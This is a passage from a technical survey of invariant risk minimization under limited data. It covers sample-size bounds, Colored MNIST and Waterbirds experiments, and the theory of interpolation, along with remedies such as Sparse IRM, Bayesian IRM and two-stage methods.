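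IRMv1 itself is more forgiving, because it weighs the penalty against the loss. For small values of the weight $\lambda$, Kamath and colleagues get similar predictors from the exact and the shifted environments. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution for the shifted ones abruptly becomes zero. A short calculation shows why. In the shifted environments the digit-only predictor has slopes of $-0.005$, $0.005$ and $0.001$, whose squares add up to 0.000051. Its total loss is 1.126, against 1.5 for the zero predictor, which has no penalty. The zero predictor therefore scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.374/0.000051$, or about 7,300. (A predictor that adjusts slightly to the noise would hold out a little longer.)

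$\lambda$ also has a lower limit, because in the exact environments it must exceed about 41 for the digit-only predictor to beat the ERM one. In random samples, the digit-only penalty averages $0.5625/n$ over three environments, which puts the upper limit at about $2n/3$. With 1,000 examples per environment, any $\lambda$ between 41 and 667 selects the right predictor from these three. With 50 examples, the upper limit is 33, which is below the lower limit, so on average no value works.

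This is why the penalty weight $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size. At any fixed $\lambda$, the predictor still relies slightly on colour even with unlimited data, because a small reliance on colour lowers the loss in proportion to its size but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. Removing that reliance requires ever larger values of $\lambda$, which are safe only with larger samples. Kamath and colleagues expect the right predictor to emerge if $\lambda$ rises at a suitable rate as the data accumulate, but they don't derive the rate and know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$ in practice. They also suggest relaxing the IRM constraint so that the classifier need only come within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in each environment, though they leave open how to implement this.

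### How many samples the theory asks for

Ahuja and colleagues build a tolerance of this kind into IRMv1 and count the examples it needs. Their version keeps every candidate predictor whose estimated penalty, averaged over environments, is at most $\varepsilon$, and picks the one with the lowest training loss. Besides the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the count depends on two quantities:

- $\nu$ is how far the chosen predictor's risk may lie above the lowest risk that the tolerance allows.
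- $\kappa$ is the smallest distance between any candidate's true penalty and $\varepsilon$. If it is tiny, some candidate sits almost on the boundary, and only a very precise estimate can put it on the correct side.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of candidates, $L$ a bound on the loss, $L'$ a bound on the slope for a single example, and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. Proposition 2 states that the method succeeds if the total number of examples exceeds

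$$\max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The proof pairs up the examples within each environment and multiplies their slopes, which turns the penalty into an average of independent, bounded terms. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks exponentially in the number of terms times $t^2$, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many examples. An invariant predictor's true penalty is zero, $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary, so $\kappa$ can be no larger than $\varepsilon$ and the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Since $\varepsilon$ limits a squared slope, halving the tolerated slope multiplies that number by sixteen.

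The formula shows how the required sample size grows, but it greatly overestimates the size itself. Suppose the only candidates are the digit-only and ERM predictors in the two-bit model with two environments, and $\varepsilon$ is halfway between their penalties. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 800 million examples, although 1,000 per environment separate the two predictors quite well.

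Proposition 4 covers *covariate shift*, where the inputs change between environments but the average label for a given input does not. ERM and IRM then have the same target, so there is no spurious feature for the penalty to remove. ERM needs $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$ examples, and IRM needs

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

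The second term doesn't contain $|\mathcal{H}|$, because the only mistake that matters is rejecting the right predictor. The first term dominates when there are many candidates, so the two methods need almost the same amount of data. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that many image benchmarks are close to this case, since people label the pictures by looking at them. They suspect this partly explains why IRM has shown no advantage on those benchmarks.

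IRM gains its edge in Proposition 5. This uses the linear model of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which spurious features may be effects of the label (*anti-causal*) or share a hidden cause with it (*confounded*). With more than $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$ examples, every solution lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the right predictor with probability at least $1-\delta$, whereas ERM stays biased however much data it gets. Proposition 6 extends the result to polynomials. (Ahuja and colleagues corrected the proof of Proposition 5 after two other researchers found an error; the main conclusions did not change.)

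The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The candidates must include the right predictor and exclude anything close to zero, which rules out the collapse that Kamath and colleagues describe. The environments must also satisfy a strengthened form of linear general position. This requires more than $2d-1$ environments for $d$ inputs, and the number grows as $d^p$ for polynomials of degree $p$. Proposition 5 therefore shows that a shortage of samples can limit invariant learning when there are many environments.

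### From 1,000 images to 60,000

Ahuja and colleagues also varied the amount of data directly, using four versions of Colored MNIST. All have two training environments, with the colour relation reversed at test:

- The anti-causal version is the original, where the colour depends on the label.
- In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. Colour alone says nothing about the label, but together with the digit it helps to predict it.
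- The hybrid version mixes these two mechanisms.
- The covariate-shift version has no flipped labels. Colour and label are associated only because of which images the researchers selected, so the digit settles the label in every environment.

They trained the same kind of network with both methods, ran ten trials at each size, and chose $\lambda$ from values between 10,000 and 100,000 using only data from the training environments. The table gives test error in per cent, written as ERM/IRM.

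| Training images | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 | 23.9 / 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 15.8 / 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 | 9.9 / 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |

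This is the best evidence for the view that samples are missing. In the anti-causal version, IRM is useless with 5,000 images but has less than half of ERM's error with 60,000, while the environments, the method and the range of penalty weights stay the same. Perfect digit recognition would give an error of 25 per cent. More data barely help ERM in the first three versions.

The confounded version is harder. Even with 60,000 images, IRM is only slightly better than guessing, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding may need more samples. Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better, as Proposition 4 predicts. The five-point gap at 5,000 images is no larger than the standard error of the IRM result. ERM also recovers here without an invariance penalty. With 1,000 images it relies heavily on colour even though the digit would be enough, and with 60,000 it mostly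 stops doing so.

In the anti-causal version, IRM's error with 1,000 images was 77 per cent, so the network was relying on the colour despite a very large penalty weight. The results with few images therefore don't look like a collapse to always predicting zero, which would amount to guessing and give an error of about 50 per cent.

### Ten variables and 50 examples

The same researchers ran linear regressions on ten input variables, where IRM helped even with 50 examples. The entries are squared distances between the estimated weights and the correct ones, averaged over 25 trials, and ERM is again listed first.

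| Examples | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.57 / 0.82 | 1.48 / 0.59 | 1.81 / 1.13 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.037 / 0.051 |
| 1,500 | 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.021 / 0.045 |
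| 2,000 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.018 / 0.035 |

A regression on ten variables has ten weights to estimate, while the image networks have hundreds of thousands. The regression's two environments also differ far more than the image environments do. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 2.0 in the other, and this hundredfold difference in variance is visible in a small sample.

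Some of the gain at 50 examples probably has nothing to do with invariance. In the confounded regressions, ERM's error falls to 0.07 with enough data, so nearly all of its 1.48 at 50 examples must be ordinary estimation error. IRM reduces that error much as any method that restrains the model's weights would, and its lead is gone by 500 examples. In the anti-causal regressions IRM keeps its lead, which suggests that the penalty is removing bias. But IRM's error stops improving at about 0.53. The condition in Proposition 5 would require more than 19 environments for ten inputs, and these experiments had two. The penalty weights were also small, at most 0.1, and more samples would fix neither problem.

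### A penalty near zero and the wrong predictor

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, reduced the original Colored MNIST from 25,000 images per environment to 12,500 and then 6,250. Halving the data cut IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed test environment from 66.9 to 58.5 per cent, and V-REx's from 68.6 to 61.3. Accuracy in an environment like the first training environment rose from 71.4 to 73.2 for IRMv1 and from 71.5 to 75.0 for V-REx, as would happen if the networks relied more on colour. At 6,250 images, both methods' results were even closer to ERM's.

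They also tracked the penalty during training, and IRMv1's penalty came close to zero at all three dataset sizes. The networks trained on less data therefore reached a low penalty while depending on colour, and a user who watched only the penalty would not have noticed the problem. Bae and colleagues call such a network a "fake invariant predictor", and credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with observing that these predictors become more likely as the number of samples falls.

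The noise calculations for the two-bit model don't predict this. In that model, a small sample makes the penalty of a fixed predictor too large, and a strict learner falls back to predicting zero. But a network can adjust its outputs on individual training images until the estimated slopes vanish, so its penalty can be low on those images without being low on new ones.

Bae and colleagues' alternative, meta-IRM, comes from meta-learning, which trains a model so that it adapts well to new tasks. Each round has three steps:

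1. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss in one environment.
2. Measure the adjusted network's loss in the other environments.
3. Change the original network so as to lower those losses, along with their standard deviation.

A step that only fits the noise in one environment is unlikely to help in another. Meta-IRM reached 70.4 per cent accuracy in the reversed environment with 25,000 images per environment, and 68.3 per cent with 12,500. It also remained accurate when the researchers imitated sampling noise by making the digit's error rates differ by up to 0.05 between environments, which hurt IRMv1. The comparison across environments seems to be essential, since accuracy fell to 13.6 per cent when both steps used the same environment.

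So a better procedure can make up for some missing data, at least on this task, but it helps much less when environments are missing. In another experiment, Bae and colleagues added a second spurious feature, a small patch in the corner of the image. One environment had error rates of 0.1 for colour and 0.2 for the patch, and the other had these reversed. When both features were misleading at test, IRMv1 reached 13.4 per cent accuracy and Meta-IRM reached 54.5 per cent, barely above guessing.

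### What later work adds

Later theory relies on weaker assumptions. In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) point out that conditions such as general position become much stronger in finite samples, where a near violation is hard to tell from a real one. They drop these conditions and instead give a guarantee that covers most new environments, provided these come from the same distribution as the training ones. For linear models with $n$ variables, the number of examples needed per environment grows roughly as $n^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their $\varepsilon$ limits the slope itself, so halving the tolerated slope takes about four times the data, compared with sixteen times under the bound from Ahuja and colleagues. However, the guarantee can require up to about $n^4$ training environments. In their experiment, which used 200,000 examples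 per environment, most of the approximately invariant sets of variables they found stayed invariant in most new environments. This result is encouraging for the theory but does not test it on small samples. Zhou and colleagues derive a sample threshold that falls as the environments become more diverse.

Other researchers have changed what the penalty compares. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) starts from the condition that some averages are equal across environments. For finite samples, it replaces this condition with a weighted penalty that requires only the mean of the noise to match. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) compares weighted losses and finds them more sensitive to spurious classifiers than the IRM gradient when the distribution of the invariant features shifts. A more sensitive penalty should need fewer examples to exceed sampling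 noise.

Findings on batch size, the number of examples used for each training step, conflict. If noise in the penalty is the problem, larger batches ought to help. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that they generally do, for both IRM and V-REx on three variants of Colored MNIST. It adds that the gradient of the IRM penalty can become so small that only drastically larger batches would make it useful. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, found instead that switching from the full 50,000 images to small batches raised the accuracy of each of seven IRM methods, and their average from 67.0 to 68.4 per cent. They argue that the randomness of small batches helps training to escape poor solutions. This means that a noisy penalty is not always harmful, but it doesn't contradict the sample-size results,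 because noise from batches changes at every step and tends to average out, while the noise in a small dataset stays the same.

The clearest later support comes from *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023), which splits a fixed amount of Colored MNIST data into more and more environments, so that each has fewer images. With 1,024 environments, or about 49 images each if they share the original 50,000, the accuracy of existing methods falls to about 50 per cent, which is what the zero predictor would score. The paper also shows that V-REx can fail once the number of environments exceeds the order of the square root of the total sample size, because the summed estimation errors then outweigh the real differences between environments. The paper discusses merging similar environments as a possible remedy, which would improve the estimates but lose some of the variation between environments.

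## The view that perfect fit is the problem

Bae and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer images brought the IRMv1 penalty close to zero and still relied on colour. According to the third account, this can happen because a model that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every environment, which leaves no differences between environments to penalise, however varied the environments are. On this view, the remedy is to keep the model from fitting every example, or to test for invariance on examples it has not fitted.

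### Two routes to a perfect fit

One route is luck. In the two-bit model, the colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other. With $n$ examples from each, the probability that the colour is right every time is

$$(0.9 \times 0.8)^n = 0.72^n .$$

The probability that the colour fits every training example is 0.19 with five examples per environment, 0.04 with ten and 0.01 with fourteen. The digit is right 75 per cent of the time, so with five examples per environment it fits all ten with probability 0.06. The colour is therefore more than three times as likely as the digit to fit a sample that small perfectly, and a learner that sees no colour errors cannot discover that their rate varies between environments.

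With fifty examples per environment, a single unrelated feature has practically no chance of matching every label by chance, but real inputs contain many features. A random bit unrelated to the label matches ten labels with probability 1/1,024, so among 10,000 independent random bits, about ten will match.

The other route is a large model. A linear model with as many linearly independent inputs as examples can match any labels exactly, because it has at least as many adjustable weights as equations to satisfy. Deep networks are usually *overparameterised*, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, and they can fit even randomly assigned labels. (A lack of common support can also leave several error-free classifiers despite unlimited data, but that is a separate problem.)

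Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST at random, and a network that fits the training data perfectly must fit those flipped labels too. A network that follows the digit must memorise that 25 per cent of the images, while one that follows the colour must memorise only 15 per cent, so a perfect fit is easier to reach by following the colour.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove a related result for ERM. Each input contains a core feature that predicts the label, a spurious feature on a larger scale, and noise unique to that example. Without the noise, a linear model cannot memorise the examples on which the spurious feature is wrong, so it has to use the core feature, and it classifies new examples correctly. With enough dimensions of noise, it memorises those examples and classifies new ones by the spurious feature.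 The spurious feature is equally easy to learn in both cases, but it causes errors on new examples only when the model can memorise the exceptions.

### Zero loss means zero penalty

Under squared loss, the IRMv1 slope is the average product of the model's error and its output. If the model interpolates, every error is zero, so the slope is zero in every environment. The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the losses across environments, is also zero because every loss is zero. The full IRM constraint holds too, because no classifier can have a loss below zero.

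Neither the loss nor the penalty can be negative, so a predictor that brings both to zero minimises the objective, whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves this for IRM and IRMv1, with similar results for V-REx and another variant. In the two-bit model, the digit-only predictor has a loss of 0.375 in each environment, so it scores worse on the objective than every predictor that fits the noise.

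Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) show in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* that if the invariant, spurious and purely random features together outnumber the training examples, a linear model that uses all of them brings the IRMv1 objective to zero. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model that ignores the invariant features does so as well. Neither result depends on how many environments there are or how they differ. Unlike data from a single environment, the data here contain differences between environments, but the model's errors no longer reflect them.

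Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction has the right sign. This loss never reaches zero, but the penalty still approaches zero as the margins grow. The slope is the average of $-m/(1+e^{m})$. If every example has the same margin, the values are as follows.

| Margin | Loss | IRMv1 slope | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
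| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 |

Any classifier that separates the two classes in the training data can move down this table by scaling up its outputs. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study IRMv1 on a linear model by adding a small penalty on the size of the weights and letting the penalty shrink to zero. The solution can then converge only to the direction of the *maximum-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. That classifier depends only on the pooled data, and ERM converges to it too.

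### Wider networks do worse

Lin and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the penalty without applying it, along with the share of test images whose prediction was vulnerable to a change of colour. Both rose as the network learned the colour. Later the penalty fell to zero as the network began to memorise the training data, while 60 to 70 per cent of the predictions remained vulnerable. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with less data. When they applied the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and a third method during training, these also fell to zero, with 20 to 40 per cent of predictions still vulnerable.

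This account and the one about sampling noise both predict that small samples do harm, so experiments with less data cannot separate them, but changing the size of the model can. Zhou, Lin and colleagues kept the 50,000 Colored MNIST images fixed and varied the width of a network with three hidden layers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for ERM on images without the colour clue.

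| Width | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | No colour clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.9 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| 160 | 20.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| 390 | 22.4 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 73.0 |
| 640 | 22.6 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 74.5 |

Beyond a moderate width, widening the network lowers accuracy under both penalties but raises it slightly in the other two columns. With 20,000 images, IRMv1's accuracy fell by 27 points between widths 160 and 640. The data and environments were the same at every width, so noise in the sample alone cannot explain the drop.

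Invariant learning can also fail without a perfect fit. With 10,000 images and the usual *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the weights small, Lin and colleagues' IRMv1 network reached 86.4 per cent accuracy in training. Colour alone would give about 85 per cent, so the network had memorised little, but its test accuracy was only 35.6 per cent. Stronger weight decay lowered training accuracy to 65.3 per cent and raised test accuracy to 49.8 per cent, and a further increase left both at about 50 per cent. Preventing memorisation therefore stopped the network from relying on colour but did not make it rely on the digit.

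### A theorem about every interpolating method

Overparameterised models often fit the noise in their training data and still predict well on new data from the same distribution, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Wald and colleagues proved that in some problems, models that fit this noise can't be invariant.

Their model has two environments. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a point in $d$ dimensions,

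$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The core direction $\mu_c$ has the same relation to the label everywhere. The spurious direction $\mu_s$, at right angles to it, has a relation that depends on the environment through $\theta$, a number between $-1$ and $1$. The learner gets $N_1$ examples with $\theta = \theta_1$ and $N_2$ with $\theta = \theta_2$, $N$ in all, knows which example came from which environment, and returns a linear classifier $w$. Its error in an environment is

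$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. The *robust error* is the highest error over all values of $\theta$. If $w$ lies at least as much along $\mu_s$ as along $\mu_c$, then at $\theta=-1$ the fraction is zero or negative, and the classifier does no better than a coin.

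Wald and colleagues define interpolation by a margin, because otherwise any classifier would count once someone added special cases for its mistakes. A classifier separates the data with normalised margin $\gamma$ if $y\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|$ exceeds $\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ for every training example. Their theorem sets $\theta_1 = 1$ and applies to any sample sizes above 65 and any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, subject to a lower limit on $\theta_2$. For each such case, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d > N$ for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

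1. A two-stage algorithm, which does not interpolate, finds a classifier whose robust error is as low as one likes.
2. Interpolation is easy. The plain average of $y_i x_i$ separates the data with normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. If the directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, every classifier that a method learns from the data and that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least one half.

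The third statement covers all learning methods, including those that use the environment labels. In these problems, $\mu_c$ is one invariant classifier that separates the data, but a learner cannot reliably tell it from the many other classifiers that separate the data equally well.

### Every fitted example adds to the spurious direction

The proof first shows that only the part of $w$ in the span of the training data matters. The data carry no information about where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point outside that span. With far more dimensions than examples, a guessed direction would be almost at right angles to both. The classifier is therefore effectively a weighted sum of examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$.

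Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, so that the spurious direction appears only in the first environment, and scale the noise so that each example has length about 1. In high dimensions, the examples are nearly orthogonal. If $w$ has length 1, the squares of the weights $\beta_i$ then sum to about 1, and the margin of example $i$ is roughly $\beta_i$. Separating the data with margin $\gamma$ therefore requires every $\beta_i$ to be at least about $\gamma$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sums of the weights in the first and second environments. Then $A$ is at least $N_1\gamma$, and $B$ is at most $\sqrt{N_2}$.

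Each example from the first environment adds both signals to $w$, and each from the second adds only the core signal. With $r_c$ and $r_s$ for the lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$,

$$\frac{\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle} \approx \frac{r_s^2\,A}{r_c^2\,(A+B)} \ \ge\ \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{N_2}/(N_1\gamma)} .$$

An invariant classifier would need $A$ close to zero, but fitting the first environment makes that impossible. Once the right-hand side reaches 1, the robust error is at least one half. The full proof accounts for the small overlaps between examples that this sketch leaves out, and gives the same condition up to a constant.

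The formula also shows why unequal environments make the problem worse. With 800 examples in one environment, 100 in the other, and the largest margin the theorem covers, $\gamma = 1/120$, the denominator is 2.5. With 450 examples in each, it is 6.7, so the spurious signal would have to be much stronger to do the same damage. A tiny margin has a similar effect, so the theorem covers arbitrarily small margins only when the core signal is weak.

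The lower limit on $\theta_2$ is $-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$, or about $-0.04$ with 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second. A clearly negative $\theta_2$ reverses the spurious relation in the second environment, so examples from there cancel some of the spurious signal from the first. With the constants in the proof, the theorem allows full reversal only if the first environment is more than 4,600 times larger than the second.

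So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for interpolating methods, but it doesn't show that they fail on every problem. It concerns linear models where the spurious signal is stronger than the core one. In a parallel line of work, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that highly interpolating estimators do not achieve the best possible error rate when an adversary can perturb the inputs.

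### Simulation and bird pictures

Wald and colleagues simulated their model with 800 examples at $\theta_1=1$ and 100 at $\theta_2=0$, with the spurious direction twice as long as the core one. They increased the dimension in steps, adjusting the noise to stay in the range where overfitting is benign. At each step they trained linear models with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO, using 15 random seeds. MMD and CORAL match the distribution of features across environments, and GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst environment.

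In low dimensions, the five methods had clearly lower robust error than ERM. Beyond roughly 100 dimensions, they began to interpolate and their robust accuracy converged to ERM's. IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM. MMD and CORAL separated the data and failed, as the theorem predicts, although they did not reach the maximum-margin classifier. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate, and it learned robust predictors as the dimension grew.

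A second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Wald and colleagues passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and expanded its 512 outputs into between 50 and 2,500 random features. They then trained a linear classifier with a fairness penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds between the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap only until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features. The classifier could interpolate with far fewer features than the 4,795 training images because separating two classes takes fewer parameters than matching arbitrary numbers exactly.

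### Imposing invariance on two numbers

The two-stage algorithm lets the model overfit first and corrects it afterwards. It splits the data from each environment in half and proceeds as follows:

1. On the first half, it computes one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each the average of $y x$ over that environment's examples.
2. On the second half, it chooses two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns the classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. It picks the pair that best predicts the labels, provided that positive examples get the same average score in both environments.

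Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \theta_1\mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + \theta_2\mu_s$. The combination $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$ contains $v_1+v_2$ times the core direction and $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$ times the spurious one. Requiring equal average scores forces the spurious coefficient to zero. If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the solution is $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$, which cancels the spurious direction and keeps half of the core one. Two numbers are too few to fit hundreds of examples by accident, so the constraint still restricts the solution.

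The method depends on varied environments as much as IRM does. With $\theta_2 = 0.9$, the same calculation keeps only a tenth of the core direction, while the noise in $w_1$ and $w_2$ remains. The guarantee therefore assumes that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1, although the full version covers smaller gaps with a trade-off. The guarantee also requires the squared length of the core direction to be at least of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller environment, and the spurious direction to be strong enough for the constraint to detect.

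On Waterbirds, adding the penalty in the second stage reduced the gap in missed waterbirds by about 20 per cent on average, regardless of the number of features. Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both stages because the penalty already relied on few examples. The experiment therefore did not test whether holding out data helps, though it does support reducing the problem to two numbers.

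### A budget for features

Sparse IRM, the proposal of Zhou, Lin and colleagues, limits what the model can use from the start of training. It attaches a switch $m_i$, either 0 or 1, to each component of the representation $\Phi$, and solves

$$\min_{v,\,m}\ L(v,\ m \odot \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le K,$$

where $L$ is the IRMv1 or V-REx objective, $v$ holds the weights of the classifier, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $K$ is the budget. Because switches have no gradient, training adjusts the probability that each one is on.

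On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, the accuracy of Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty rose from 63.5 per cent at width 64 to 73.6 per cent at width 640. At width 640, plain IRMv1 scored 60.2 per cent and sparsity without the penalty only 23.5 per cent, so sparsity restores the penalty's effect but doesn't replace the penalty. With ResNet-18, a much larger image network, Sparse IRM raised accuracy from 72.5 to 87.4 per cent on pictures of objects with misleading background colours, close to the 87.9 per cent of a network trained without the misleading clue. On a harder dataset that pairs each photograph with a misleading digit, accuracy rose from 51.3 to 63.9 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent without the clue.

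As a further check, Zhou, Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict each image's colour from the representations that plain IRMv1 and Sparse IRM had learned on Colored MNIST. Its accuracy on test images was 89 per cent with IRMv1 and 50 per cent with Sparse IRM, which is no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers a linear model with separate invariant, spurious and random features. If $K$ equals the number of invariant features, selecting exactly those features gives the lowest objective of any selection within the budget, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. In practice the number of invariant features is unknown, although the experiments were not sensitive to $K$. The intuition is that there are too many spurious and random features to fit within the budget. But sparsity fails without the penalty, which shows that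 colour alone takes up very little of the budget. The environments must therefore still differ enough for the penalty to exclude colour.

### Averaging over classifiers

Bayesian IRM leaves the size of the model alone and changes what the penalty compares. For a given feature extractor $u$, it estimates a probability distribution over the classifiers $w$ that could sit on top of it, once from the pooled data ($q_u$) and once from each environment's data $D^e$ ($q_u^e$). It then maximises

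$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_{q_u}[\ln p(D^e \mid w,u)] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_u}[\ln p(D^e \mid w,u)] - \mathbb{E}_{q_u^e}[\ln p(D^e \mid w,u)]\Big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises features for which an environment's own distribution fits its data better than the shared one. If the features are invariant, the two distributions converge as the amount of data grows. Averaging over plausible classifiers makes the comparison less dependent on how one classifier happens to fit the sample.

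Lin and colleagues tested it on random subsets of Colored MNIST with a network of width 390. The entries are test accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | No colour clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

With 10,000 images, widening the network from 64 to 1,024 lowered Bayesian IRM's accuracy only from 67.4 to 63.5 per cent, but lowered V-REx's from 55.2 to 32.4 per cent. With ResNet-18, Bayesian IRM's accuracy was 78.1 per cent on the coloured objects and 59.3 per cent on the paired images, lower than Sparse IRM's on both.

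Not all of these gains are evidence about perfect fit. Lin and colleagues also ran a linear regression with four inputs, which cannot fit 500 noisy examples exactly. When they cut the data from 5,000 examples to 500, test error still rose from 2.15 to 13.75 for IRMv1, but only from 1.82 to 3.86 for Bayesian IRM. Here Bayesian IRM must be reducing the effect of ordinary sampling noise.

The method treats only the classifier as uncertain. If the feature extractor memorised the training labels, the distributions could agree in every environment and the penalty could vanish again. This did not happen in the test with 10,000 images, where training accuracy stayed at 66.7 per cent. Averaging also does not supply missing environments. Wang, Yuan and colleagues point out in *A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that labelled examples from the test environment can be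 necessary when there are few training environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds that IRMv1 overfits, and extends the penalty to extrapolated environments.

### Held-out data and pretrained networks

Many practitioners now start from a pretrained network and retrain only its last layer on held-out data, which resembles the two-stage algorithm. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why this often helps. It uses pretrained image and text networks on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds, and measures *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land.

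They first suspected that the features of training examples collapse onto their class averages during training, while those of held-out examples do not. They found no such collapse within the usual training time, or even when they trained more than three times as long. They then varied the balance between common and rare groups in the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the two were equally balanced, it did no better than ERM on all the data.

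Hill and colleagues' result weakens the idea that held-out data are enough on their own. It doesn't refute the two-stage algorithm, because they retrained without any invariance constraint, while that algorithm also uses environment labels to constrain its second stage. The result suggests that the second stage needs some information about the spurious feature, either from the balance of the data or from labels.

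Held-out predictions can supply part of that information. Bayat and colleagues train two networks on random halves of the data and use each network to predict the labels of the half it did not train on and so has not memorised. They then train a final model that puts more weight on the examples these predictions got wrong. The method uses no group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 54.3 to 89.9 per cent on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, accuracy rose only from 67.2 to 68.1 per cent.

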